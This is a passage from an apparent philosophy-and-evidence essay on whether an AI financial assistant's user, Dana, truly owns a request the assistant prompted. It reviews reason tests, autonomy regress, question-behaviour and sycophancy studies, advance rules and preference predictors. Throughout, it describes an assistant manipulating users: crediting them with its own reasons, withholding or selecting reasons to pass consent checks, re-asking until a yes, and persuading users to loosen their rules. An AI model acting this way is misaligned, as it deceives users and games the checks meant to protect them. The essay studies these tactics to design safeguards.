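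An assistant can also obscure the source of a reason it supplied by crediting the user with it. *Dead Cognitions* (2026) calls this attribution laundering and argues that it reinforces itself, because a user who wrongly takes credit becomes less able to notice when it happens again. For example, Dana might say that money is stressful, and the assistant might reply, "You've put your finger on it: you need your savings out of reach." If she later gives this as her reason, she may sincerely think it was hers. A separate program could guard against this by checking the log to see who mentioned the reason first.

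### Taste, eloquence and ordinary learning

The test favours people who explain themselves well. A lawyer might give three new reasons for almost any plan, including one the assistant talked her into. Someone else might say only "I'm no good with money", although he has wanted a locked account for years. An assistant that expected a polished argument would trust the lawyer and reject the other user. It could do better by accepting plain answers and asking a short follow-up question, since a person can be ready to answer for a choice without being eloquent. This would help the second user, but it wouldn't show whether the lawyer's reasons were what led her to make the request.

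Many good wishes also rest on taste or habit. Dana may like having a fixed amount to live on each month. If "I just like it" counts as a reason, almost any request can pass, but if it doesn't, the test will reject some wishes that are plainly the user's own.

One answer is to count a taste as a reason but ask whether other reasons ever outweigh it. Dana can love having a fixed budget and still hold back some cash when her car is making a strange noise. She doesn't have to explain why she loves it. For minor requests, such as changing the colours on her spending chart, there is no need to ask for a reason.

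The most serious objection is that people constantly learn reasons from others. If a doctor tells Dana that she has high blood pressure and she cuts down on salt, her reason came from the doctor, but the decision is clearly hers. A test that counted only reasons absent from the conversation would reject her decision, just as the counterfactual test rejects requests that result from good advice.

The test would also reward an assistant for explaining less. If the assistant lists every good reason for the locked account, Dana has no new reason to give, and her request fails. If it just recommends the account and lets her think of a reason, her request can easily pass. An assistant would therefore have the best chance of getting permission by withholding its reasons, but we want an adviser to share them.

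### Would the user drop the request if a reason proved false?

A weaker version of the test ignores who supplied the reason and checks only whether the user would drop the request if a reason she gave proved false. If Dana wants the plan because it saves time, she should lose interest if she learns that her bank already pays most of her bills automatically. If she would, her request can count as her own even though she learned about the time saving from the assistant.

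It isn't enough to check one reason at a time. Suppose Dana gives two reasons, the time she would save and last year's missed payment, and she asks for the plan whenever its total support is at least 5 points. In these three cases, she gives the same reasons but they carry different weights:

| Time saved | Missed payment | Assistant's recommendation | Drops the request if one reason is false? | Drops it if both are false? |
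|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | No | No |

When each reason is worth 6 points, either is enough by itself. If the assistant considered only what she would do if one reason were false, it would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It also needs to consider what she would do if both were false. Three reasons would give it seven combinations to check.

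If she would keep the request without either reason, something she didn't mention is supporting it. In the table, that is the assistant's recommendation, but the answers would look the same if it were a long-standing preference for fixed budgets. A request that the user would keep without any of her stated reasons therefore needs a closer look, but the assistant didn't necessarily cause it.

The assistant might ask, "Would you still want this if it didn't save you time?" Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies gives us reason to distrust the answer, because it shows that people can be as wrong about what would affect them as about what did. In the study, 152 students read an extract from a novel, and some of them were given a version without one descriptive passage. Including the passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Yet students who had read it tended to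 say that it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it tended to predict that it would have.

The assistant should wait for a real error rather than invent one to see how Dana reacts, because inventing one would be another way of deceiving her. When she gives a reason that the assistant can check, it should check it. If the reason is false, the assistant should tell her and see whether she still wants the plan.

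This handles the lie about the 8% interest rate better than the counterfactual test did, because the assistant has to correct the figure before acting. If Dana then drops the request, the assistant no longer has permission to act. If she still wants the account at the true rate of 2%, her request no longer relies on the lie.

An assistant can still get around the check by choosing which true reasons to mention. It could tell Dana about the interest she would earn and leave out the repair bill she struggled to pay in March. Her reasons would all be true, and she might sincerely say that she would drop the request if any of them were false. The check would also miss the influence of a year of praise for thrift, because by then Dana would truly want to be thrifty and would give that as her reason.

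## How testing a request influences the user

Suppose Dana says she wants the locked account because it would stop her from lending money she can't spare. If the assistant asks whether she stands by that reason, her answer will be another judgement the assistant may have shaped, and the question itself may change her mind. These problems are different, but both take the form of a regress, in which each answer seems to require another.

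The regress of authority concerns what makes a wish Dana's own. If a wish counts only when a further judgement endorses it, that judgement seems to need endorsing too, even if the assistant could read her mind without disturbing it. The regress of measurement concerns how to find out whether a request is her own. Asking Dana influences her, and that influence would need a further test. Agreement among philosophers about what makes a wish someone's own would not solve this problem.

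### The regress of authority

Suppose Dana's wish to lock up her savings counts as hers because she approves of it. What makes the approval hers? There are three possible answers, which Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation*, treats as a trilemma:

1. **A further endorsement does.** That endorsement then needs another, and the series never ends.
2. **Nothing does.** The series stops at an attitude that Dana has never endorsed, and we have to explain how it can give her wish an authority that it lacks itself.
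3. **Something other than endorsement does.** The theory is then incomplete until it tells us what that is.

Frankfurt tried to stop the series in two ways. He first argued that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that questions about higher levels no longer arise. If Dana firmly makes up her mind to be thrifty, she doesn't also have to approve of her approval. But a persuasive assistant could cause both her desire to be thrifty and her commitment to it. Frankfurt later required only that a person be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she isn't dissatisfied with them. A lack of dissatisfaction isn't another attitude, so it doesn't need endorsement itself.

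The philosopher Sarah Buss thinks this standard is too easy to meet. As Weimer explains her argument, nobody can form an intention without endorsing the goal and the action in some minimal way. When Dana types "yes" on her worst evening, she intends to type it, so she already endorses it in that sense. By this standard, almost everything people do on purpose would count as self-governed. Requiring people to endorse their actions willingly would be too strict, because people often govern themselves while doing something they wish they didn't have to do. Dana might hate giving up concerts and still decide for herself that she must.

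The series could end at an attitude that a person cannot stand back from and reject, if there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds only one plausible candidate, the desire to govern oneself. But if that desire lies behind everything a person does, it is also present when she fails to govern herself, so its presence can't show whether she is governing herself.

Buss and the philosopher Peter Railton conclude that we should stop looking for something the person does, such as deliberating or endorsing. Buss roughly holds that an intention is not autonomous if a disabling condition produced it. A condition is disabling if people who had it as a lasting trait typically couldn't meet their basic needs without exceptional effort. Extreme exhaustion would probably qualify. If exhaustion like that produced Dana's "yes", her request would fail Buss's test, whatever she thought of it.

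Weimer replies that this view faces the same trilemma, since we can ask why healthy functioning should have any authority. Buss implies that healthy functioning is part of what the person is, so nothing else has to authorise it. Weimer accepts that kind of answer but thinks a theory of deliberation can use it too. He would seek no authority beyond a person's capacity to reflect, because that capacity is part of her identity as a rationally reflective being. When Dana uses it to decide, the decision is hers without a further judgement approving of how she reflects.

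She also needs some ability to notice when she should reflect. Weimer imagines people who reflect at random times, or only when they don't need to. They would make many important decisions without using the capacity that gives a decision its authority. An assistant could encourage a similar pattern by asking Dana to confirm every $12 bill and never pointing out the large transfers.

Any fixed stopping point is open to an objection about manipulation. If its authority depended on how it came about, that authority would come from something earlier, and it wouldn't be the stopping point. So its history can't matter, even if a manipulator put it there. Weimer describes a mad scientist who gives his victim an irrational way of making decisions, along with the belief that she has good reason to keep using it. A theory that stops at her satisfaction with her own methods implies that the resulting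 decisions are autonomous.

Weimer's proposal handles this case better, because an irrational procedure is not a capacity to reflect. He also distinguishes implanting an intention from implanting capacities that the person then uses to form one. A scientist who implanted in Dana the wish to lock up her savings would bypass her judgement. If the scientist instead gave her a working ability to deliberate, the decisions she made with it could still be hers.

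His proposal gives less protection against a year of praise for thrift, which would change what Dana reasons from but not her ability to reason. Weimer thinks an action is more autonomous if the person has also reflected on the attitude behind it, but the assistant may have influenced the other values Dana would use in that reflection.

I think the regress of authority is less of an obstacle to an override rule than it first appears. The assistant only needs to stop at something it didn't produce, such as a plan Dana wrote down before they first talked about money. It doesn't need a complete theory of what makes a wish authoritative. This requirement is stricter than Weimer's, and it makes a wish's history matter again, because the rule has to guard against one particular influence, the assistant's own. A plan that came from Dana's parents would satisfy it, even though she didn't choose their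 influence either.

### How a question can change the answer

Suppose the assistant asks Dana, "Do you really want this?" The question could affect her in at least three ways. It could create doubt, because "really" suggests that the assistant has spotted a problem. It could strengthen her commitment, because after saying yes twice she may feel foolish backing out. Or it could give her a new preference. If she had never considered how long to lock her money away, she might settle on a year while trying to answer.

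Research on constructed preferences suggests that the third possibility is common. According to the studies that *Constructive Alignment* reviews, people often form a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever comparisons and cues are at hand. For example, they view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. Their stated preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

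The assistant could ask Dana which of two accounts she would choose, or how much she would pay to be able to withdraw her money early. Choosing an account might make her compare interest rates, while naming a price might make her think about emergencies. Both questions are reasonable ways to ask about the same decision, but her sincere answers could suggest that she wants different things.

The order of questions matters too. Dana may be more likely to say she wants the locked account if the assistant first asks whether she trusts herself with money. Some researchers model such effects with mathematics borrowed from quantum theory, in which the order of two measurements can change the results. In these models, a preference may have no definite value until someone asks about it.

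A question can disturb an existing preference or create a new one. If Dana already had a firm wish, the assistant could in principle estimate how much its question moved her and allow for that, but if she had no view, there is no earlier answer to recover. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue similarly about public opinion in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They think polls and other methods can represent what a population wants more or less reasonably, but that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. If the same is true of Dana's view about the length of the term, the assistant should treat her answer as a decision she is making now, and it can make sure the question is fair.

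### Does asking change what people do?

Psychologists have spent decades studying the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about an action changes how likely they are to do it. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

Most effects are smaller. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests involving about 55,000 people. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials involving about 104,000. The table gives the results in standard deviations. If half of a group would have done something anyway, the first effect (0.24) would raise that share to roughly 60%, and the second (0.06) to between 52% and 53%.

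| Evidence | Effect of asking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wood and colleagues, all 116 tests | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| The same, adjusted for studies that probably went unpublished | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| Wood and colleagues, 21 tests of consumer behaviour | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Miles and colleagues, 43 health trials | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| The six of those trials with a preregistered plan | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

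The last row is the strongest reason for caution about the others. Asking had no detectable effect in the preregistered trials, where researchers had registered their plans in advance and so had less freedom to report only what worked. In the 37 health trials without such a plan, the effect was 0.09. However, the preregistered results varied considerably between trials, and when Miles and colleagues instead selected trials with a low risk of bias, they found a small effect of 0.07.

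Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as the review by Wood and colleagues, noted that their own earlier review had reached different conclusions from that one. They considered the case for using such questions in public health limited. There is also no agreed explanation of the effect. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, sorted the many proposed theories into four groups. Wood and colleagues found little support for the best-known ones, such as the idea that a question brings a person's existing attitude to mind or makes her uncomfortable about not living up to it.

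Consumer decisions are the most similar to Dana's, and they showed one of the largest effects. But that figure comes from only 21 tests, and across the whole review, effects were larger in laboratories and among students than in ordinary settings. I expect one neutral question would change few people's minds about locking up their savings for a year. It could still matter for users who are nearly undecided, whom an assistant has the most reason to ask.

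Wood and colleagues found that questions had more influence on behaviour that other people would approve of, and no reliable influence on risky or undesirable behaviour. Most people approve of saving, so asking Dana whether she intends to save may push her towards the plan the assistant has already recommended.

Changing the question's wording might reduce the problem. Questions asking people to predict their behaviour had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for questions about their intentions, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the ten tests that also asked people how much they would regret acting or not acting, the effect was only 0.08. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so an experiment would need to test whether the wording itself reduces the effect. The effect faded as more time passed between the question and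 the behaviour, so an assistant could reduce it by waiting before it acts on the answer.

### A reflection agent that kept asking

These studies mostly asked a question once, often on a form. An AI assistant can respond to the answer and ask again. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) is an audit of what happened when an AI agent did this with people thinking about their careers. It was released in September 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference.

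The conversations came from a randomised trial. For four days, young adults either discussed their careers with an agent based on GPT-4o or answered nearly identical questions in an online journal. The trial ran first with students and then with a larger national sample. In the larger study, agent users ended up slightly less committed to their plans than journal writers and slightly more doubtful about them, with differences of 0.04 to 0.08 on a standardised scale. Random assignment makes these differences reasonable evidence that the format had an effect, but the trial doesn't show which feature of the conversations was responsible.

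The researchers used AI models, which they had checked against human coders, to classify all 17,930 messages from 185 people and the agent. They were looking for decision demands, meaning messages that asked the person to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. In the larger study, each person received an average of 10.1. The agent's instructions called for decisions at these points, and people using the journal were asked for the same decisions, but only once each.

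In 45% of its demands, the agent also praised or reassured the person, often endorsing an option while asking them to choose. People answered 1,145 demands, and 15.3% of those answers were something other than a decision. In one exchange, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying widely for jobs would work better. The person wanted to combine them. The agent agreed that this made sense, then asked which felt like the right next step, and the person guessed they would seek advice first.

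When people declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again. Of those repeated exchanges, 55% ended in a commitment and one in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration. These commitments averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale of how certain people sounded, about half a point below other commitments.

A single demand for a decision didn't have the same effect on how certain people sounded. Decisions the agent had asked for averaged 4.31 for certainty, compared with 4.35 for decisions people volunteered. People also sounded slightly more certain at the end of a session than at the beginning. An operator who read only the end of each conversation would have thought the questions were helping people make up their minds.

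People who received more decision demands reported more career doubt after the trial. Each standard deviation increase in demands was associated with a 0.25 standard deviation increase in doubt, after the researchers adjusted for initial doubt, age and gender. The amount of praise a person received didn't predict any outcome after similar adjustments.

The demands may not have caused the doubt. The agent asked again when people were indecisive, and indecisive people may have ended up with more doubt anyway. The association was also the only one of 32 that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, in a sample of 107 people. It fell to 0.13 when the researchers left out the day with the most demands, and in the smaller student study it was 0.10, which chance could easily explain. Nepal and colleagues describe pressure to decide as a possible explanation that needs to be tested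 in an experiment.

The weaker commitments after repeated demands are still a good reason for caution. Suppose the assistant asks Dana whether she wants to lock up her savings, and she says, "Maybe some of it." If it keeps asking until she says yes, it may record a firm permission that she never gave. Nepal and colleagues recommend asking for a decision once, accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praising an option in the same message. These rules work well with an override rule, because an assistant that doesn't get a clear yes can keep to its default.

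### When the questioner agrees with the user

The assistant might instead discuss the decision with Dana before asking for her answer. Many chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to, so the discussion could make her more certain without making her better informed.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic chatbots affect users in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half to a version that didn't. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the second group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict.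 They also rated the chatbot's responses higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Nobody in these experiments faced the conflict without an AI response, so we can't tell how much of the difference arose because the agreeable chatbot made people more sure of themselves and how much because the other one made them less sure. This matters for an assistant trying to find out what Dana wants without changing it, because a sceptical partner may influence her as much as an agreeable one.

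An assistant's agreement can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from what she hears. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a rational person who receives examples chosen to fit her hypothesis and treats them as a fair sample. Suppose Dana is 60% confident that the locked account suits her. She would expect to have managed without her leftover money in 80% of past months if it does, and in 50% if it doesn't. The assistant reminds her of three months in which she managed.

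If those months were a random sample, her confidence should rise to 86%. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and each month multiplies them by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which gives odds of about 6.1. But if the assistant picked the months because they supported her, and could have found three like them whether or not she was right, she should still be 60% confident. The reminders are true and her arithmetic is correct, so her only mistake is assuming that nobody selected the evidence.

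*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence that chatting doesn't always entrench people. Its experiment, which did include a group with no chatbot, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or didn't, and then chose.

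The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. For instance, people who had leaned towards giving a stranger a lot of money and people who had leaned towards giving little would end up giving more similar amounts. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

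The most likely explanation is that the chatbot also told people useful things they had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreement pushes people towards their initial positions. But people who used that version still ended up no further apart than people who had no chatbot.

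This is encouraging about the quality of advice, but a conversation still isn't a neutral test. The chatbot changed people's choices and made them more confident in those choices, even in tasks with no correct answer. If Dana talks the plan over and then confidently confirms it, her confidence doesn't show that the conversation left her wish unchanged. People in both experiments also brought their own position to the chatbot, whereas Dana got hers from the assistant, so if the assistant agrees with her about the locked account, it is only repeating its own view.

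### Does the regress of measurement end?

Even if every check influences the user, the assistant does not necessarily need an endless series of checks, each correcting the one before. A regress is vicious if nobody can rely on any step until they have completed all the others, as in an endless series of endorsements where each gets its authority from the next. A series of checks need not be vicious, because an answer can be good evidence even if the question changed it a little. How much the assistant can rely on the answer depends on how far further questions could change it.

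Suppose an operator finds that one check changes the share of users who want the locked account by 8 percentage points, and that each further check changes it by a quarter as much as the last. The changes are then 8, 2, 0.5 and so on. Even if they all go in the same direction, the total after any number of checks is less than

8 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 10.7 points.

If 90% of users wanted the account before any checks, at least 79% would still want it after a thousand checks, so the operator could safely say that most users want it. If only 55% wanted it at the start, the share could fall to just over 44%, so whether a majority wants the account could depend on how often the assistant asks.

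The total depends on how fast the changes shrink. The middle column of the table gives the total if the second check has half the effect of the first, the third check has one third the effect of the first, and so on.

| Number of checks | Each change is a quarter of the last | Changes of 8, 8/2, 8/3, … | Every change is 8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 24 |
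| 5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 40 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 23.4 | 80 |
| Limit | 10.7 | None | None |

If the changes don't shrink, five checks could cut a 90% share to 50%, and the only limit is that a share must stay between 0% and 100%. In the middle column the changes shrink, but too slowly for their sum to have a limit. Moving the share by 40 points would still take 83 checks, more than any sensible assistant would make. In practice, the operator needs to know the total effect of the few checks it might use.

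There is little evidence about which column is closest to the truth. Wood and colleagues found no sign that asking more questions had a larger effect, but most of their studies asked only one question about what people intended or expected to do. The career agent's repeated demands were associated with weaker commitments, which suggests that a second question can sometimes do harm. But those people hadn't decided yet, whereas an assistant testing a request would often be asking again after the user had already said yes.

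Even a proven bound would cover only the influence of the checks, not that of the original suggestion. If the assistant's proposal had raised the share of people who want the account from 30% to 90%, their answers might still barely change under questioning. The bound would also apply to the group rather than to Dana, because individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can with the suggestion.

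An operator could measure the size of these changes by randomly assigning users to receive no checks, one, two or three, with the same wording and the same delay before the assistant acts. It could then compare how many people in each group cancel the transfer during a two-week cancellation period. Asking everyone a final question instead would add a check to every group, including the one meant to have none. The operator would also have to repeat the experiment with different wordings, since "Do you really want this?" and "Shall I go ahead?" may push people in opposite directions.

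The later changes are the hardest to measure. If the share is near 50%, an operator would need about 600 users per group to detect a change of 8 points, almost 10,000 to detect 2 points, and more than 150,000 to detect half a point. These figures assume the usual standards for such experiments, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Few operators would have enough users to confirm that the changes keep shrinking. But an operator has to measure only the first change if it decides in advance that the assistant will ask only once and accept whatever the user says.

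## Tests that do not question the user

Asking Dana even one question will influence her. The regress of measurement is therefore a reason to look for evidence beyond her present answers. The assistant could consult rules she wrote before it suggested anything, or estimate what she would have asked for without its suggestions. An auditor could also examine the assistant's behavior instead of her state of mind.

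### Rules the user sets in advance

People have preferences about how their preferences form. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these preference-change preferences. Dana might be glad to become thriftier by reading about money, but not by hearing every night that she is careless with it. She would end up with the same wish either way, so the assistant can't tell from that wish alone which influence she accepts.

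In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest that a system could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. They criticise methods that penalise departures from a baseline, because some users welcome the change and causal analysis alone can't identify which users do.

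Asking before every influence would mean questioning Dana constantly. Instead, she could answer once, on the day she installs the assistant and before it reads her bank statements. Her rules might be:

- Tell me about fees and mistakes whenever you find them.
- Recommend a financial product only if I have asked about saving or borrowing.
- Don't propose anything new after 9 p.m. or within two days of an overdraft.
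- If I turn a suggestion down, don't raise it again for six months.

When Dana later replies, "Yes, set it up," the assistant checks the history of her request against these rules, which it can do without asking her anything. If the assistant proposed the locked account on the evening of her overdraft, and she hadn't asked about saving, her reply doesn't count as permission.

Rules like these can also accommodate differences between people. Philosophers and economists often assume that a person's true preferences are those she would have when calm, unhurried and fully informed. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. Someone who feels this way could allow late-night suggestions, which a rule written for everybody might forbid.

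Some evidence suggests that people have views to record. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. Most respondents did not raise this objection, so an operator would still need default rules for users who haven't stated a view.

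*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes similar advance controls over when AI agents may be present. An agent could run in the background only if the user had chosen to allow it, but it would need no separate permission for a task that she actively started. A prompted request falls between these cases, because the assistant raises the subject but Dana gives the instruction. She would have to specify in her rules that agreeing to a proposal is different from starting a task.

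The form Dana fills in to set the rules can also influence the answers. Somebody wrote it, chose its examples and decided which boxes to tick by default, and pre-ticked boxes had a large effect in the experiment on end-of-life care. But the form covers kinds of influence, not the locked account, and Dana completes it before the assistant has proposed anything. A consumer organisation could write the form and test its wording on other people. Some influence would remain, but it would not come from the assistant whose permission is in question.

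The bigger problem is that the assistant might persuade Dana to change her rules. Ashton and Franklin think people's preferences about their own preferences are relatively stable. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they accept that a system could try to shift these deeper preferences and then influence the user with her apparent consent. They don't know how easy this would be. Dana's assistant could spend months telling her that her rule about financial products is costing her money, and if she then deleted the rule, the assistant's proposal would comply with the rules that remained.

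The operator could prevent this by holding Dana to her original rules, but those rules might then bind her after she had changed for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developer trains it on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

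Suppose Dana banned product recommendations when she was in debt and knew little about saving. Two years later, she has paid off the debt and taken a course in personal finance, but has forgotten the ban. If the assistant now suggests an ordinary savings account and she agrees, her request fails the test because of a rule she no longer needs.

Dana is still better off than Charlie, because her rules restrict how the assistant may influence her, not what she may ask for. She can raise the subject of savings accounts herself. The operator could also let her tighten her rules immediately but loosen them only after a week's delay, and only if she brought up the change. This would protect her from loosening them on one bad evening. But after a year of praise for thrift, she might raise the subject herself and happily wait the week. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about periodically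 updating a system's record of what a person wants. If the system has entrenched someone's preferences, that person may simply express them again at the next update.

### Predicting what the user would have asked for

A prediction can reflect how Dana has changed since she filled in the form. It would estimate whether she would have asked for the locked account this month if the assistant had said nothing. A good predictor could give an answer for Dana individually, whereas withholding suggestions at random gives the operator figures for groups.

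The best evidence on such predictions comes from medicine. When a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, discuss a review of 16 studies that compared patients' answers to hypothetical scenarios with their surrogates' predictions. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin.

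Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. They could compare the rule with the surrogates only in some scenarios, which were probably easier than average. In those, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, so knowing the patient personally seems to have added little.

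It is unclear whether talking to the patient beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit in the studies they reviewed, and *I Wish I Knew* describes similar results. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a study where surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were substantially more accurate. The same paper reports a median agreement of 71% in scenarios involving cognitive impairment.

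These percentages can also make predictions look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a hypothetical stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96% of surrogates predicted correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "drug" for everyone would have been correct 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

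A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Because almost all the patients and almost all the surrogates chose the drug, chance alone would produce about 95.1% agreement, so

kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

The same problem would arise with the locked account, which 120 of 1,000 users in the earlier example asked for without a suggestion. A predictor that always predicted that users wouldn't ask would be right 88% of the time, but it would reject every prompted request. A useful predictor has to distinguish users who would have asked anyway from those who said yes only because of the suggestion.

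A human predictor may also have a stake in the answer. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates try to respect their partners' wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. Dana's brother knows her well, but he borrows money from her, so he might sincerely believe she would want to keep her savings available.

### Can AI predict better?

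Researchers have begun to test software for the same medical task. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

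Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further by training a language model on a patient's own writing and records. They cite a study in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Some critics object that such a model wouldn't understand the patient's reasons, and others that it could never predict her choice with certainty. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives can't offer certainty either, and that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment even if nobody knows why.

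Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the proposal faces a dilemma. If the patient's records contain statements about the treatment, her family and doctors should read those statements. If the records contain no such statements, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani also doubts that the 85% study supports the proposal, because the researchers put each interview into the model's prompt instead of training the model on it.

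*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives another reason for caution about language models. Showing them 20 of a person's moral choices barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another. Therefore, the examples contained useful information that the language models mostly did not use.

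Marchegiani would replace prediction with a search tool that finds a patient's relevant statements and displays them word for word, with their dates and contexts. For Dana, it might find a message she sent her brother last year saying she wanted her savings out of reach. Such a message seems better suited to an override rule than a percentage does, because anyone can check whether she wrote it before the assistant influenced her. Unlike a statistical model, though, the tool couldn't combine many small clues that mean little individually, such as years of spending records.

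Prediction is also harder to justify for Dana than for an unconscious patient, because Dana can say what she wants, while a doctor may have no better evidence than an imperfect guess. If a model gives a 70% chance that she would not have asked for the account, the assistant would need a strong reason to trust the model over her clear request.

It would be hard to check whether the model was right. Earp and colleagues note that even patients who recover may not give the answer they would have given before their illness. Similarly, once Dana has heard the suggestion, she can't answer as someone who hasn't. An operator could withhold the suggestion from some users and test the model on them, just as medical researchers test predictors on people who can still answer. That would show how often the model is right overall, but not whether it is right about Dana.

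In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for patients supported using predictors, but participants worried that someone might use them to deny expensive care. If the operator earns a commission on locked accounts, it has a similar reason to prefer a predictor that shows strong demand for them.

### Predictors trained on influenced behaviour

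A predictor can be biased even if nobody intends it, because it may learn from behaviour that the assistant has already shaped. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an individual feedback loop, in which a decision changes a person's characteristics and the developer then trains the next model on those characteristics.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, provides a mathematical model of such loops. It divides the outcome into a stable part, which doesn't depend on the predictor, and a part that the prediction itself causes. Suppose 12% of users would ask for the locked account without any suggestion, and the assistant promotes it more heavily when the predicted share is higher. If each predicted percentage point adds 0.6 points to the share who ask, then

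share who ask = 12 + 0.6 × predicted share.

After each round, the operator retrains the predictor on what users did, so the share of them who asked in one round becomes the prediction for the next.

| Round | Predicted share | Share who ask |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 23.5% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 27.7% |
| Limit | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The limit is 12 / (1 − 0.6) = 30. At that point the predictions match users' behaviour perfectly, so an operator who only compared the two would find no error. But the predictions are two and a half times the share of users who would have asked without a suggestion.

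The loop can also rank groups of users in the wrong order. Suppose 20% of one group would ask without a suggestion, and each percentage point in the prediction adds only 0.2 points to the share who ask. The prediction for that group settles at 20 / 0.8 = 25%. The more suggestible group in the table settles at 30%, although a smaller share of its members wanted the account to begin with. The assistant would then be more confident that a request is the user's own when the user belongs to the more suggestible group.

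Hardt shows that the stable part can sometimes be recovered. In the table, the predicted share rises by 7.2 points and then by about 4.3. Dividing the second increase by the first gives 0.6, the strength of the influence, and subtracting 0.6 × 12 from 19.2 gives the original 12%. This works here because the strength of the influence and the stable part stay the same from round to round. If they change, the ratio may no longer measure the influence.

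Even a correct calculation removes only the effect of the predictions. If the assistant had already praised thrift to everybody for a year, the resulting wish to save would count as part of the stable 12%. The operator could avoid this by training only on records from before users started using the assistant, but those records would become less useful as people's lives changed.

### Judging the assistant's conduct

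It may be easier to find out what the assistant did than what Dana would have wanted. The result of a conduct test depends on whether the assistant deceived her, hid an interest in her answer or repeated a suggestion she had declined, and on whether its developer trained it to obtain agreement. Like the objective test for entrapment, it does not consider the user's disposition.

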